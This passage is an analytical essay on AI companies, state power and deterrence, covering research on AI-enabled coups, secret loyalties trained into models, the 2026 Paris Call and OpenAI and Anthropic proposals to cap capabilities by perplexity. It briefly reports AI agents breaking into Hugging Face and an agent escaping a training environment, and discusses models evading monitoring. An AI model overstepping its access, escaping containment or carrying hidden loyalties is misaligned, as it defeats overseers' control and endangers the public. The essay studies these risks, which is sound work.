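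Deterrence needs reassurance as well as threats. China would have to believe that an American company that stopped training one model had not started another elsewhere, and the company would have to believe that stopping would prevent an attack. Washington can make promises for a company only to the extent that it can see and control what the company does. Deterrence would therefore work better against a state that can probably direct its firms. A state with little control over its companies might be unable to give in to a threat.

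### A private seizure of power

The hardest case for the theory is a company, or its leader, that gains a decisive strategic advantage before its home state acts. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this check on power. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at the skills most useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks.

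"AI-Enabled Coups", a paper from Forethought, describes three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a system that other people use and trust. A few people could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves and use them to gain power until they could stage a coup. Forethought's summary of the paper lists leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to try, even in established democracies.

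Davidson describes three routes to power in an interview, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025). Plotters could subvert the existing armed forces, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

A private army is the route that most resembles the East India Company, and it seems the least likely to succeed against a functioning state. A company would need drone or robot factories, which are hard to hide. It would also depend on other firms for chips and usually on a public grid for electricity, which the government could cut off within hours. Its staff could quit, as nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. The company would also rely on the police to protect its buildings, and they could arrest its executives.

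Some of these obstacles would last longer than others. Cutting off new chips would work only slowly. Staff become a weaker check as AI does more of their work, which is what Davidson and colleagues worry about. Electricity and the police would remain strong checks for longer, if officials realized they had to act and still controlled their own computer systems.

A secret loyalty in a company's models could defeat both conditions. The government might install the models throughout its armed forces and keep supplying the company with power and protection, without knowing that the models would obey someone else in a crisis. The plotter would then not need a private army. This seems more dangerous than open revolt, because all four obstacles depend on someone noticing and resisting.

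Planting a secret loyalty in an AI would still be difficult. The plotter would have to hide the loyalty from colleagues and tests, and it would have to survive later training. The plotter would also have to trust the AI not to act on aims of its own, which developers cannot take for granted. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI cites the incident as a reason to prepare for risks that do not start with malicious people.

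Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several groups. They also recommend that governments oversee frontier projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Anyone trying to subvert an army that bought its AI this way would have to corrupt more than one company's models.

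Giving the state more control would reduce the risk from a company's leader but could increase the risk from a head of state, which is one argument for keeping several AI projects instead of one. The illustration of States A and B leaves out this second risk, since it counts a high chance of state control as a strength no matter what the government wants to do with it.

If a company leader succeeded before the state acted, foreign governments might have no time to form an alliance, and the home state would be the first to lose its independence. Resistance would have to start inside the country, from other developers, the company's staff, the courts, the legislature and the armed forces. Waltz deliberately left domestic politics out of his theory, but a government worried about this danger has to consider them, because its security may depend on whether another country's institutions can restrain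 that country's companies and its leader.

### Agreements that companies join

States have often used treaties to limit each other's weapons. In 2026, AI companies began joining such agreements. On November 9, several companies and governments signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron.

Counts of the signatories differ because the list changed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies, with the statement still open to new endorsements. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies. It added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitted the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral.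 Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which goes further than a review before release. Companies and governments agreed to share information about serious incidents. But the declaration sets no common limits on risk and no penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

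American developers thus made promises to foreign governments that their own government did not make. This looks like the triangular diplomacy that Strange described, but the promises could conflict with American policy. If Washington ordered a developer to keep a dangerous flaw secret, the developer would almost certainly follow that order over the Paris Call. The declaration relies on states, since its signatories promise to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognize.

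OpenAI proposed firmer limits on November 30, when Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training environment. The proposal did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

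OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a model's uncertainty about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations. Developers often use the logarithm of this number, called loss, and lower is better for both. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and admitted that they would help competitors see where the company stood.

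Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, because he wants to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the two companies' figures are not directly comparable, since each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

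Kaplan also made three objections to using loss as a limit, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out in detail:

- Loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
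- A company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model any weaker.
- A limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give models aims that people did not intend.

Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Ivanov's independent estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* supports the objection that loss misses much of the progress. Open models with the same perplexity still improved about 52 percent as fast as the best open models overall. If this were also true of closed models, which Ivanov doubts we can assume, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

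This problem also arose in arms control when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and its signatories then competed to build large cruisers. The problem is harder for OpenAI and Anthropic because they do not yet agree on what to count, whereas the signatories knew roughly how to count each other's ships.

A company that proposes a measure also influences which limits governments will consider. Srivastava and Bullock treat this ability to set the agenda as a form of power that is harder to see than lobbying or campaign money. Outsiders have reason to be wary, because established developers could write rules that suit their own models and burden newcomers. The agreements between Vickers and Armstrong show how easily competitors can cooperate for their own benefit. An agreement to slow down could also break antitrust law, although this risk may be smaller if each company adopts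 the limits individually, which is how Kaplan describes the proposal.

Still, a home state would find it hard to reverse a company's decision to hold back, because it would struggle to make unwilling researchers train a more capable model. But the state could give its money and contracts to a less cautious developer. One company's restraint would then slow progress very little, unless the other leading developers, including those in China, accepted the same limit or their governments imposed it.
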